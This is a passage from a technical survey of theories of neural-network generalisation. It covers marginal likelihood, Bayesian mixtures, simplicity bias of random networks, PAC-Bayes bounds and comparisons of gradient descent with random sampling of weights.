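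Lotfi and colleagues also propose leaving out the early predictions. Their *conditional marginal likelihood* starts at example $m$:

$$\ln p(z_m,\dots,z_n\mid z_1,\dots,z_{m-1})=\sum_{i=m}^{n}\ln p(z_i\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}).$$

With $m=85$, the larger wave model scored 28.9 and the smaller one 11.45, so the ranking was now right.

Lotfi and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks when they ranked 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. With wider priors the correlation became negative, even though the width of the prior had little effect on accuracy. The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy for all the priors, although a few large, overconfident networks did not fit the pattern. The marginal likelihood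 failed partly because it was estimated with the Laplace approximation, which penalises a network for its number of weights even if the function it computes is simple.

This work also qualifies the link between marginal likelihood and training speed that *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) uses to estimate how well models will perform. A class that learns quickly tends to have a smaller sum of log losses during learning, and so a higher marginal likelihood. But a class can learn quickly after a very poor first prediction and still have a low marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues found that two network designs that did well with little CIFAR-10 data fell behind two others when there was more.

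The conditional marginal likelihood is only a partial remedy, because someone who tries enough priors can still overfit to the examples used for scoring. Computing it is also close to testing on held-out data, so it helps more in choosing a model than in explaining why that model generalises. The same is true of a bound with a data-dependent prior.

### A guarantee for a mixture of all models

A Bayesian learner can avoid choosing a single model by predicting with a weighted mixture. The mixture gives a sequence of labels $y$ the probability $M(y)=\sum_h P(h)\,p_h(y)$, where $p_h(y)$ is the probability under model $h$. No term in this sum is negative, so $M(y)\ge P(h)\,p_h(y)$ for every $h$. Taking logarithms gives

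$$-\log_2 M(y)\ \le\ -\log_2 p_h(y)+\log_2\frac1{P(h)} .$$

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any model in the class by at most the logarithm of one over that model's prior weight. This holds for every sequence of labels, without assuming that the examples are independent or that any model is right. If a model has prior weight $2^{-10{,}000}$, the mixture's total loss is at most 10,000 bits higher than that model's. This is at most 0.2 bits per label over 50,000 labels, and 0.01 bits per label over a million.

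Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, use a version of this guarantee to argue that large models should learn well. With continuous weights, any single setting has zero prior probability, so they consider all settings whose predictions are close to the true distribution. Let $W_\epsilon$ be the total prior weight of the settings whose KL divergence from the truth is at most $\epsilon^2$ bits per example. Dropping all other settings from the mixture can only lower its probability for the data, and the remaining ones lose at most $\epsilon^2$ bits per example on average. The expected excess loss per example is therefore at most

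$$\epsilon^2+\frac1n\log_2\frac1{W_\epsilon}.$$

The number of weights does not appear in this formula. Suppose a network predicts well whenever 5,000 particular weights each lie in the correct eighth of their prior range, and the other weights make no difference. Specifying the correct eighth takes three bits for each of the 5,000 weights, so $W_\epsilon$ is $2^{-15{,}000}$, whether the network has one million weights or ten million. Over 50,000 labels, the 15,000 bits come to 0.3 bits per label.

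Feder and colleagues call a function simple if the parameter settings that nearly reproduce it have a large total prior probability. In a linear model, this probability is roughly the same for all functions. In a deep network, it can differ enormously between functions because many settings give the same function. The mixture then learns simple functions from few examples and uses complicated ones only when the data require them. On this view, the redundancy of a large network helps it generalise. Feder and colleagues therefore recommend an almost uniform prior over the parameters and rely on the architecture to favour simple functions.

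The argument assumes that some setting of the network reproduces the true distribution exactly, although the paper outlines ways to relax this. The bound above also covers only the average loss while the mixture is still learning. The paper's bound for predictions after training uses the posterior weight near the truth instead of the prior weight, so it is small only if the posterior has already concentrated there. Most importantly for the generalisation puzzle, the argument doesn't establish how much prior weight a real network gives to functions that classify photographs correctly. If that weight were tiny, the same formula would allow a very large excess loss.

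## Do networks favour simple functions before training?

Researchers can measure the prior probability a network gives to different functions, without training it, by drawing its weights at random many times and counting how often each function appears. If random weights mostly produced simple functions, and real tasks were simple too, the network would favour the right functions before being trained on any data.

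### From weights to functions

Every setting $\theta$ of a network's weights gives one function $f_\theta$. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the *parameter-function map*. It turns any distribution over weights, such as the Gaussian from which training usually starts, into a prior over functions:

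$$P(f)=\Pr_{\theta}[f_\theta=f].$$

Many weight settings give the same function, so this prior can be very uneven. For example, one simple perceptron takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2>0$ and 0 otherwise. It can compute six of the 16 possible functions of those inputs. If both weights are drawn independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero, the function that always answers 0 has probability 1/4, and so does the function that answers 1 whenever either input is 1. The other four functions have probability 1/8 each.

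Chris Mingard and others proved a general version in 2019. With seven variables there are 128 possible inputs, and a random perceptron of this kind is equally likely to output 1 on any number of them from 0 to 127. The function that always outputs 0 therefore has probability 1/128. If all $2^{128}$ labellings were equally likely, its probability would be $2^{-128}$.

### The coding-theorem argument

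Algorithmic information theory suggests that such a preference for simple functions should be common. Suppose a universal computer runs a program written by coin tosses, and let $P_U(x)$ be the probability that it outputs the string $x$. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that

$$2^{-K(x)}\ \le\ P_U(x)\ \le\ 2^{-K(x)+c},$$

where $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$ and $c$ does not depend on $x$. The lower limit is easy, because the shortest program for $x$ has $K(x)$ bits and the coin tosses produce it with probability $2^{-K(x)}$. The upper limit means that longer programs for a complex string never add up to much.

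A network is not a universal computer, and Levin's proof of the upper limit relies on $P_U$ being uncomputable, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain in their *Supplementary Information*. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore use a weaker result for computable maps, which two of them had published with Kamaludin Dingle:

$$P(f)\ \le\ 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $\tilde K$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. One can describe an output by describing the map and then giving the output's place in a list of outputs ordered by probability. At most 1,000 outputs can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so about ten bits can identify any of them. A frequent output therefore has a short description if the map does.

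The argument assumes that the map is much simpler than its typical outputs and that many weight settings lead to the same function. The first assumption may fail for functions that take only 128 bits to write down, because a program that simulates the network may be longer than the function's description. The argument also shows only that probable functions must be simple. A simple function need not be probable, and a map that gave every function the same probability would satisfy the bound. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether real networks have the bias.

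### Counting functions of seven variables

Valle Pérez and colleagues chose a network small enough that its possible functions can be counted. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs (units that output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it), and one output. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible combinations of inputs, so it can be written as a string of 128 bits. There are therefore $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, and the network can express almost all of them.

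The team drew up to $10^{10}$ random weight settings. Some functions appeared very often, though if all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be about one in $10^{19}$. The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to $1/(r\ln 2^{128})$, a formula with no adjustable numbers, which gives about 1% for the most common function. If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, of which the sample was large enough to measure only about the top ten. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

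They measured complexity with a method from file compression. *Lempel-Ziv complexity* counts the new patterns that appear as one reads a string from left to right, so a repetitive string scores low. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. A function's probability also correlated with other complexity measures, including the length of the shortest logical expression for the function. When the team trained the network on different target functions, its error on unseen inputs rose with the target's complexity.

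### Weakening the bias

A network that favours simple functions might generalise on simple targets for some other reason. Testing whether the bias is responsible means changing it and seeing whether generalisation changes too. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) does this with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs.

They drew the initial weights from a Gaussian whose width was set by $\sigma_w$. In a very deep tanh network with small weights, different inputs become more alike with each layer. With large weights, small differences grow until similar inputs give unrelated outputs. Physicists call these regimes *ordered* and *chaotic*. For infinitely many layers and no bias terms, the border is at $\sigma_w=1$. If $\sigma_w$ also goes to infinity, Mingard and colleagues show that every function becomes equally likely, so the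 preference for simplicity disappears.

Their network had ten layers of 40 units and again took seven input variables. They trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no training errors, starting from 1,000 initial settings. About $1.8\times10^{19}$ functions fit such a training set, and one picked at random does no better than guessing on the other inputs. With $\sigma_w=1$, the network generalised well on simple targets and usually found functions simpler than the target. With $\sigma_w=8$, it did much worse on simple targets and usually found functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

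The network with $\sigma_w=8$ still had a strong bias towards simple functions, with the simplest about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to make a random network likely to be simple, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each function's probability falls as $2^{-K}$, all levels of complexity have about the same total probability. The network with $\sigma_w=1$ was close to this balance. If the probability fell only as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as probable as those of complexity 20. A random network would then almost always be complex, even though each simple function would still be far more probable than each complex one.

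Mingard and colleagues also discarded every trained network whose complexity exceeded a set limit. A learner with no bias did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error grew in proportion to the increase in the limit. Raising the limit hardly affected the network with $\sigma_w=1$, because it rarely learned the more complex functions this allowed.

### Predicting what training finds

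Bayes's rule can turn these measurements into a prediction. As in the physicists' count of surviving students, a function with error $\epsilon$ fits $n$ random examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an error of 10% and 64 examples, this is about 0.1%. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and estimated that the share of trained networks ending at complexity $K$ is proportional to

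$$P(K)\times\big\langle(1-\epsilon)^n\big\rangle_K .$$

The first factor is the total prior probability of functions with complexity $K$, which depends only on the untrained network. The second is an average over the five most accurate functions of that complexity, and it depends only on the target.

For three targets and several training set sizes, this product reproduced the main features of what gradient descent found, both with $\sigma_w=1$ and with $\sigma_w=8$. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. Changing $\sigma_w$ also changes how training proceeds, which could have explained the difference in error by itself, but the calculation gives much the same difference without any training. The calculation requires the target's answers on all 128 inputs, so it cannot predict results on an unknown target.

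The evidence on images is less direct, because the function space was too large to calculate the second factor and so there was no prediction to test. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until they fitted every label. Error on new images rose with $\sigma_w$ and with depth, both of which push a network towards chaos. For MNIST, they measured complexity by the *critical sample ratio*, which estimates how densely decision boundaries lie around the images. Raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 2 made complex functions much more common among untrained networks. Networks with a stronger bias towards simple functions did much better on true labels, and their advantage shrank when the team corrupted 25% or 50% of the labels, as it did for Boolean targets.

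### The referees' objections

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the Boolean setting extremely unrealistic and thought an honest title would mention only "10-layer 40 hidden width feedforward networks on 7 Boolean variables". The authors replied by comparing their network to the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that explains how magnetism arises despite being far simpler than any real material. Their network can compute every one of the $2^{128}$ functions and can be made to overfit, so it presents the full generalisation puzzle. The referee still opposed publication. The authors then added an experiment with 128 variables. An ordinary network again generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and a network with slightly larger $\sigma_w$ did not generalise at all.

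Another referee liked the simple setting but asked twice for statistical tests of the match between predicted and trained networks. The revised paper includes them. The reply to the first referee defends the method convincingly, but how far the result applies to photographs still depends on the image experiments, which are far less complete.

### Which networks have the bias?

Tanh networks with large weights are unusual in practice, but some other networks are exceptions too. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measured the complexity of random networks by the frequencies in their outputs, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and how far their outputs compress. The preference for simplicity depended on common components, namely ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the signals in a layer).

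Only the ReLU networks in the study preferred simple functions at every depth and weight size, partly because rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change the predictions of a ReLU network without bias terms. Other designs had a weaker preference or none, which helped them learn complex functions such as modular arithmetic. The study also found that networks of similar complexity can have different biases, so matching the target's complexity helps but is not enough for a network to generalise.

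*Neural Redshift* reports that transformers with random weights also produce sequences of low complexity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* compared sequences of length 100 from GPT-2, an early language model, with uniformly random ones. Both the trained model and an untrained copy produced simpler sequences on average, a difference extremely unlikely to arise by chance. But this test shows only that the models have some preference for simplicity. The chaotic network with $\sigma_w=8$ strongly favours simple functions but generalises badly, and a network like it could also pass the test.

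### Is it Kolmogorov complexity?

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so experiments use substitutes such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which detects repetition but can miss other patterns. For example, a short program can generate the digits of $\pi$, but they contain almost no repetition for a file compressor to remove. Mingard and colleagues report that several complexity measures agree on Boolean functions, but they knew of no such comparison for image datasets.

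The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. It takes one line of code, but a network can do worse than guessing on it. A network's preference for simple functions therefore only partly matches program length, which also depends on the chosen programming language.

A recent theorem makes an exact connection, though for the size of the weights and not for random networks. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers a transformer that applies the same block again and again while its working memory grows. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, up to some maximum. For any $p\ge1$, the smallest weights that compute a function $f$ satisfy

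$$\min_{\theta:\,f_\theta=f}\ \frac{\sum_i|\theta_i|^p}{\delta^p}\ \sim\ \frac{K(f)}{\log_2K(f)},$$

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. With $p=2$, the sum is the quantity that weight decay penalises.

The proof converts networks into programs and back. A network with $N$ non-zero weights has a description of about $N\log_2N$ bits, most of which encode the positions of those weights. Conversely, one can store a program in the positions of $N$ weights of size $\delta$, at about $\log_2N$ bits per weight, and add a small circuit that reads and runs it. To leading order, a program of one million bits needs about 50,000 such weights.

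In the limit of very complex tasks, the best possible network compresses the data almost as well as the best program, if the penalty on weights has the right strength. This requires finding the global minimum, and Musat does not claim that training does so. The theorem also does not cover ordinary networks that process their input once, because they cannot run arbitrary programs.

It also does not imply that random weights favour short programs. Musat considers ever larger looped networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weight norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost all the networks produce no output. It is an open question whether the networks with many non-zero weights still favour simple programs.

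### Infinitely wide networks

Counting works for 128 inputs but not for thousands of images, where even the most probable labelling may never appear in a sample. For very wide networks, one can estimate these probabilities instead. A network's output is a sum of contributions from the units in its last hidden layer, each multiplied by its own random weight. As the number of units grows, the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian. The outputs $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ for $n$ images are then jointly Gaussian, with density proportional to

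$$\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\,y^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}y\big).$$

A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. The architecture enters only through the matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between the outputs for images $i$ and $j$. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, the correlation between the outputs for two inputs at an angle $\phi$ is

$$\rho=\frac{\sin\phi+(\pi-\phi)\cos\phi}{\pi}.$$

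The signs of the two outputs agree with probability $1-\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Two inputs at 30 degrees to each other get the same label in about 84% of random networks, and two at right angles in about 60%. Such a network therefore tends to give similar images the same label before any training.

The probability of a labelling is the chance that all $n$ outputs have the right signs. It has no simple formula for large $n$, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used an approximation called expectation propagation. They first checked the Gaussian assumption on ten MNIST images, few enough to count how often each labelling occurs. A network with two hidden layers of 784 units gave nearly the same frequencies as the Gaussian process. They also estimated how likely random convolutional networks are to produce different labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings were again simpler, as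 measured by the critical sample ratio.

One referee of the 2025 paper thought that this limit had already largely solved the puzzle. Existing theory predicts a Gaussian process's error from its covariances, and the error is low if the target can be built from a few of the patterns the process favours most. The authors replied that such calculations show how large the error is but not why real tasks match the favoured patterns, and the referee accepted this. But the simplicity account has a similar gap, because it works only if real tasks are simple. Some evidence suggests that they are. By one estimate, MNIST images vary in only about 15 effective dimensions out of 784, and CIFAR-10 images in about 35 out of 3,072.

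### How well does the prior predict test error?

For a network with no training errors, the PAC-Bayes bound depends on the labels only through $P_{\text{fit}}$, the prior probability of fitting them all. Valle Pérez and colleagues computed this bound for two-class versions of three datasets, with 10,000 training images each. The last column of the table, derived from their bounds, gives $\log_2(1/P_{\text{fit}})$, the number of bits needed to send the training labels in a code based on the prior.

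| Dataset | Network | Test error (%) | Bound (%) | Bits for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3 | 13.4 | 2,100 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1 | 16.9 | 2,700 |
| FashionMNIST | Convolutional | 7.1 | 17.5 | 2,800 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 7.0 | 18.8 | 3,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0 | 48.5 | 9,600 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1 | 51.8 | 10,500 |

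Listing the labels directly takes 10,000 bits. For digits and clothing, the prior gives the true labels a far higher probability than tossing a coin for each label would. For CIFAR-10 the prior barely helps, and for the fully connected network the approximation puts the probability below that of coin tossing. Guessing gives an error of 50% here, so the prior alone guarantees almost nothing about CIFAR-10, although the trained networks do learn from it.

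Valle-Pérez and Louis later proved a version that covers almost every function drawn from the posterior, not only their average error. They also explained why it should follow learning curves. Suppose the error after $n$ examples is $bn^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Each new label then costs about as many nats as the current error rate, so the total is

$$\ln\frac1{P_{\text{fit}}}\ \approx\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}b\,i^{-\alpha}\ \approx\ \frac{b\,n^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

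Dividing by $n$ gives a bound of about $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error. If the error halves whenever the data quadruple, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the bound is twice the error. The exact factor holds only if the chance of a mistake does not vary too much between images, but the bound falls at the same rate as the error either way.

In the experiments, the exponent $\alpha$ depended mainly on the dataset, and the bound ranked the datasets in roughly the right order. The bound also reproduced the fully connected network's unusual exponent on some datasets. The estimated exponents were often inaccurate in absolute terms, probably because of errors in expectation propagation. With too few examples, the bound could also rank an easier dataset as harder.

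The bound also tracked some effects of architecture. Pooling layers summarise neighbouring parts of an image by their average or maximum. On 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, the bound correctly ranked average pooling best, maximum pooling next and no pooling last. It also tracked the effect of depth in a convolutional network on MNIST. Across modern architectures trained on 15,000 images, higher bounds went with higher test errors, but the actual differences in error were too small to tell whether the remaining mismatches came from the theory or the approximations. The calculation becomes impractical beyond about 100,000 examples because the computation required grows with the cube of the number of examples.

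The bound misses the effects of width and training method because its predictions come from untrained, infinitely wide networks. Applying them to trained networks assumes that training selects functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability. Infinitely wide networks of this kind also do not learn new features from the data. Mingard and colleagues regard feature learning as a refinement of a basic ability that the prior already explains, but they expect it to be important for the success of deep networks on large datasets. They also think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds.

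## Does training behave like sampling from a Bayesian posterior?

The *volume hypothesis* says that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. If so, almost any method that finds a fit should find one that generalises well. An alternative view is that trained networks generalise because gradient descent favours unusually good solutions among the many that fit the data. Researchers can test the volume hypothesis by replacing gradient descent with random sampling.

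### Guess and check

The simplest replacement for gradient-based training is *guess and check*, which redraws all the weights at random until the network fits every training example. This rules out settings that don't fit and leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. Bayes's rule does the same if the likelihood is 1 for a network that fits and 0 for any other, so the result is one random draw from the posterior.

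Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a guarantee for this method. Suppose a random draw computes the target function with probability $p$, and imagine listing the guesses before seeing any data. The target typically appears within the first $1/p$ or so guesses. It fits every possible training set, so the search never goes past it, and the chosen model comes from a list of about $1/p$ models fixed in advance. A model with true error above $\epsilon$ fits $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$. The chance that any such model on the list fits is therefore at most about

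$$\frac1p\,e^{-\epsilon n},$$

which becomes small once $n$ exceeds $\ln(1/p)/\epsilon$. The full theorem allows for variation in the length of the list. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the draw, the error is at most $\epsilon$ if

$$n\ >\ \frac{\ln(1/p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

If $p$ is $2^{-10{,}000}$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound guarantees an error below 14% with 50,000 examples. The PAC-Bayes bound gives a similar figure for the average error over the posterior, but this bound applies to a single draw. It also implies that, for nearly all training sets of this size, settings with an error above 15% make up less than $10^{-40}$ of the volume that fits the data.

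### Narrow teachers

The guarantee is useful only if $p$ is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues show that $p$ is fairly large, even for a very wide network, if a narrow network can compute the target. The narrow network (the teacher) has $d^*_l$ units in layer $l$. The wide network (the student) has the same number of layers, with $d_l$ units in layer $l$. Every weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability. Each unit has a multiplier for its input, similar to those in common normalisation methods.

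A student computes the teacher's function if it contains a copy of the teacher and all its other units have a multiplier and bias of zero. The remaining weights of those units can then take any value. Counting only the numbers that have to be right gives

$$\ln\frac1p\ \le\ \sum_{l}\big(d^*_l\,d^*_{l-1}+2d_l\big)\ln Q .$$

For example, a teacher with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 10 units and four possible values per weight has 1,272 weights. A student with 1,000 units per hidden layer has about 2.1 million weights, but the bound on $\ln(1/p)$ is only about 10,000 nats. About 100,000 examples are then enough for an error of 10%, compared with 29 million under a bound that counts every possible student. Without the multipliers, switching off a unit takes more weights, so about 300,000 examples are needed.

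The theorem assumes that a narrow teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the bound would match the 25% ImageNet error of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, if a teacher with about 159,000 weights labelled the images correctly. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists, because ordinary training might fail to find it. The theorem also concerns random networks, so it applies to gradient descent only if gradient descent doesn't favour the rare bad solutions.

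### Do SGD and the posterior find the same functions?

Chris Mingard and others compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Bayesian sampling in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). They trained a wide, fully connected network on 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, stopping when it fitted them all, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. Each pattern of 100 labels counted as one function. They collected about 100,000 functions from SGD and as many from the posterior of the matching Gaussian process. Mingard's *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises and extends this work.

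The same function, with one error in 100, made up about half of both collections. The average errors were also close, at 1.88% and 1.61%. More generally, the probability of finding a function $f$ by training was roughly

$$P_{\text{SGD}}(f)\ \propto\ P_{\text{posterior}}(f)^{a},$$

with $a$ usually equal to or somewhat above 1, so training favoured the most probable functions slightly more than the posterior did.

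This agreement is not very surprising, because the weights below the last layer hardly move when such a wide network trains. The match was worse for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Its overall error was similar to that of its Gaussian process, but the two made mistakes on different images. The Gaussian process got two of the test images wrong about 75% of the time, and the trained network only about 5%. Mingard attributes the difference to features the network learned during training.

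Another experiment used tanh networks with very large initial weights, which have a weaker preference for simple functions. On MNIST, a single draw from the posterior (the Gibbs learner) had an average error of 41%. Networks trained with Adam had an error of about 10%, close to that of a majority vote over the posterior (the Bayes predictor), so training behaved more like the Bayes predictor than the Gibbs learner. If the prior matched the task, the Gibbs learner's average error would be at most twice the Bayes predictor's. The roughly fourfold difference suggests that this prior suits MNIST badly.

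### Experiments with up to 32 images

Guess and check works on networks of ordinary width, but only with tiny datasets. If a random network is no more likely than coin tosses to match 32 two-class labels, finding one that fits takes about four billion guesses. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), by Ping-yeh Chiang and others, proposed the volume hypothesis and reports small experiments of this kind. Networks found by guess and check generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD when their training losses, adjusted for the size of the weights, were similar.

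Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to a poor choice of initial weights for SGD. Chiang and others had drawn them uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. With weights this large, the loss is already tiny when the network first fits the data, so the gradients almost vanish and training effectively stops. The decision boundary then stays close to the training points.

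Peleg and Hein trained a small convolutional network on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With large initial weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not benefit from the smaller weights, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change its predictions. Almost all the networks found by guess and check improved when SGD trained them further. On this task, typical networks that fit the training data generalise clearly worse than the ones SGD finds.

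Peleg and Hein found the same in other architectures and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Wider networks did better with SGD, but width made little difference to guess and check or to the chance that a random network fitted the data. Greater depth made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

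### Estimating volumes with methods from physics

Physicists have methods for estimating volumes too small to find by random sampling. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) studied small networks that learn to separate two interleaved spirals from 40 noisy points. He estimated the *entropy*, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings, at each training loss and test accuracy. For the largest network, which had four hidden layers of eight units, Adam gave an average test accuracy of 78% after the longer of two training runs, while typical weight settings with the same training loss had 87%.

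*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to four tasks with 40 to 2,500 training examples. It used molecular dynamics, which treats the weights like particles moving under forces. Typical weight settings with low training loss generally did at least as well as networks trained with SGD. The journal version (2026) adds that this "high-entropy advantage" is larger in narrower networks. In one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

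*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) reports that the advantage is also larger in *grokking*, where a network fits its training data long before it predicts well on new data. The paper suggests that gradient-based training "cools" the network too quickly and traps it in an atypical state that generalises badly.

### Width against depth in matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that either explanation can be right, depending on the network's shape. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix, one whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns, from weighted sums of its entries. There are too few sums to determine every entry. The model is a product of weight matrices, like a neural network, optionally with an activation function between them.

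As the width $k$ grows, the entries of a product of random weight matrices become independent Gaussians. The measurements the learner has seen then carry no information about the unseen ones, so guess and check does no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. With Gaussian weights, any remaining advantage shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt k$. For two layers without an activation function, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights still recovers the matrix if the measurements are suitable. This is the first proven case in which guess and check is worse than gradient descent.

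Greater depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, guess and check almost always succeeds. Its chance of failure falls as $1/d$ for $d$ layers. The proof assumes no activation function and a product rescaled to a fixed size.

Neither theorem extends directly to photographs. The width result depends on the entries becoming independent, whereas very wide random networks tend to give similar images the same label. The depth result depends on a bias towards rank one that happens to match the target.

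### Counting binary networks

The experiments that favoured SGD used at most 32 images, while many of those that favoured volume used more data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) therefore varied the number of examples. Every weight in its networks is $+1$ or $-1$, so the volume of a set of solutions is the number of weight settings in it. The base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper version has a second convolutional layer, and a wider one has 128 hidden units instead of 64.

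They wanted the *density of states* $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. Nobody could check all $2^{75{,}958}$ settings, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the settings that corrects its own estimate of $g$. The estimate starts at 1 everywhere. Each step proposes flipping a few weights, typically three to nine, and accepts the change with probability

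$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

where $A'$ and $Q'$ are the new counts. The algorithm then multiplies the estimate for the walk's current position by a factor $f$, initially 2.718. Common combinations soon have high estimates, which pushes the walk towards rarer ones. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm replaces $f$ with its square root and starts a new round. When $f$ is almost 1, the estimates are proportional to the true counts.

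Several walkers covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged settings. The longest run took 645 hours. Among settings that fit all the training images, the counts peak sharply at one test accuracy, so random sampling from these settings would almost certainly give that accuracy. The table compares it with the average for SGD, in per cent.

| Dataset | Network | 30 examples: random / SGD | 300 examples: random / SGD | 600 examples: random / SGD |
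|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 81.7 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 80.0 |
| MNIST | Wider | 30.9 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 87.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Base | 31.7 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 75.7 |
| FashionMNIST | Deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 72.4 |
| FashionMNIST | Wider | 33.4 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.8 |

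SGD's advantage fell by more than half between 30 and 600 examples in all six cases. For the base network on MNIST, it fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. Most of the change came before 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, the advantage grew slightly in three cases, but by less than the typical variation between SGD runs.

These results show that typical solutions can generalise well without gradient descent. With 600 examples, random sampling reaches 66% to 77% accuracy, far above the 10% expected from guessing. But gradient descent still helps at that size. On MNIST, SGD does better with 300 examples than random sampling does with 600, for all three networks.

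Whether the two methods are converging depends on the measure. Pakman and colleagues also tested gradient descent using the full training set at each step, which reached 88.5% accuracy with the base network and 600 MNIST examples. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

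Pakman and colleagues argue that dataset size reconciles the earlier findings. Dataset size cannot be the whole explanation, since typical networks already beat trained ones on the spirals with only 40 points. Task difficulty and the network's shape probably matter too, though the studies disagree about how shape affects randomly sampled networks.

| Study | Task | Effect of width | Effect of depth |
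|---|---|---|---|
| Ge Zhang | Two spirals | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Pairs of image classes | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten image classes | Better in five of six cases | Better in three of six cases |

The results for binary networks do not show what happens with continuous weights, larger architectures or tens of thousands of examples. Binary networks also have no zero weights, so the theorem about narrow teachers does not directly apply to them.

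### The volume around a trained network

For larger networks, one can estimate the volume around a solution that training has found. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained weights and move in random directions until the network's predictions change by a set KL divergence, usually 0.01 nats. They use these distances to estimate the probability that random initial weights would land in the same neighbourhood. The learning coefficient describes how fast a similar volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter.

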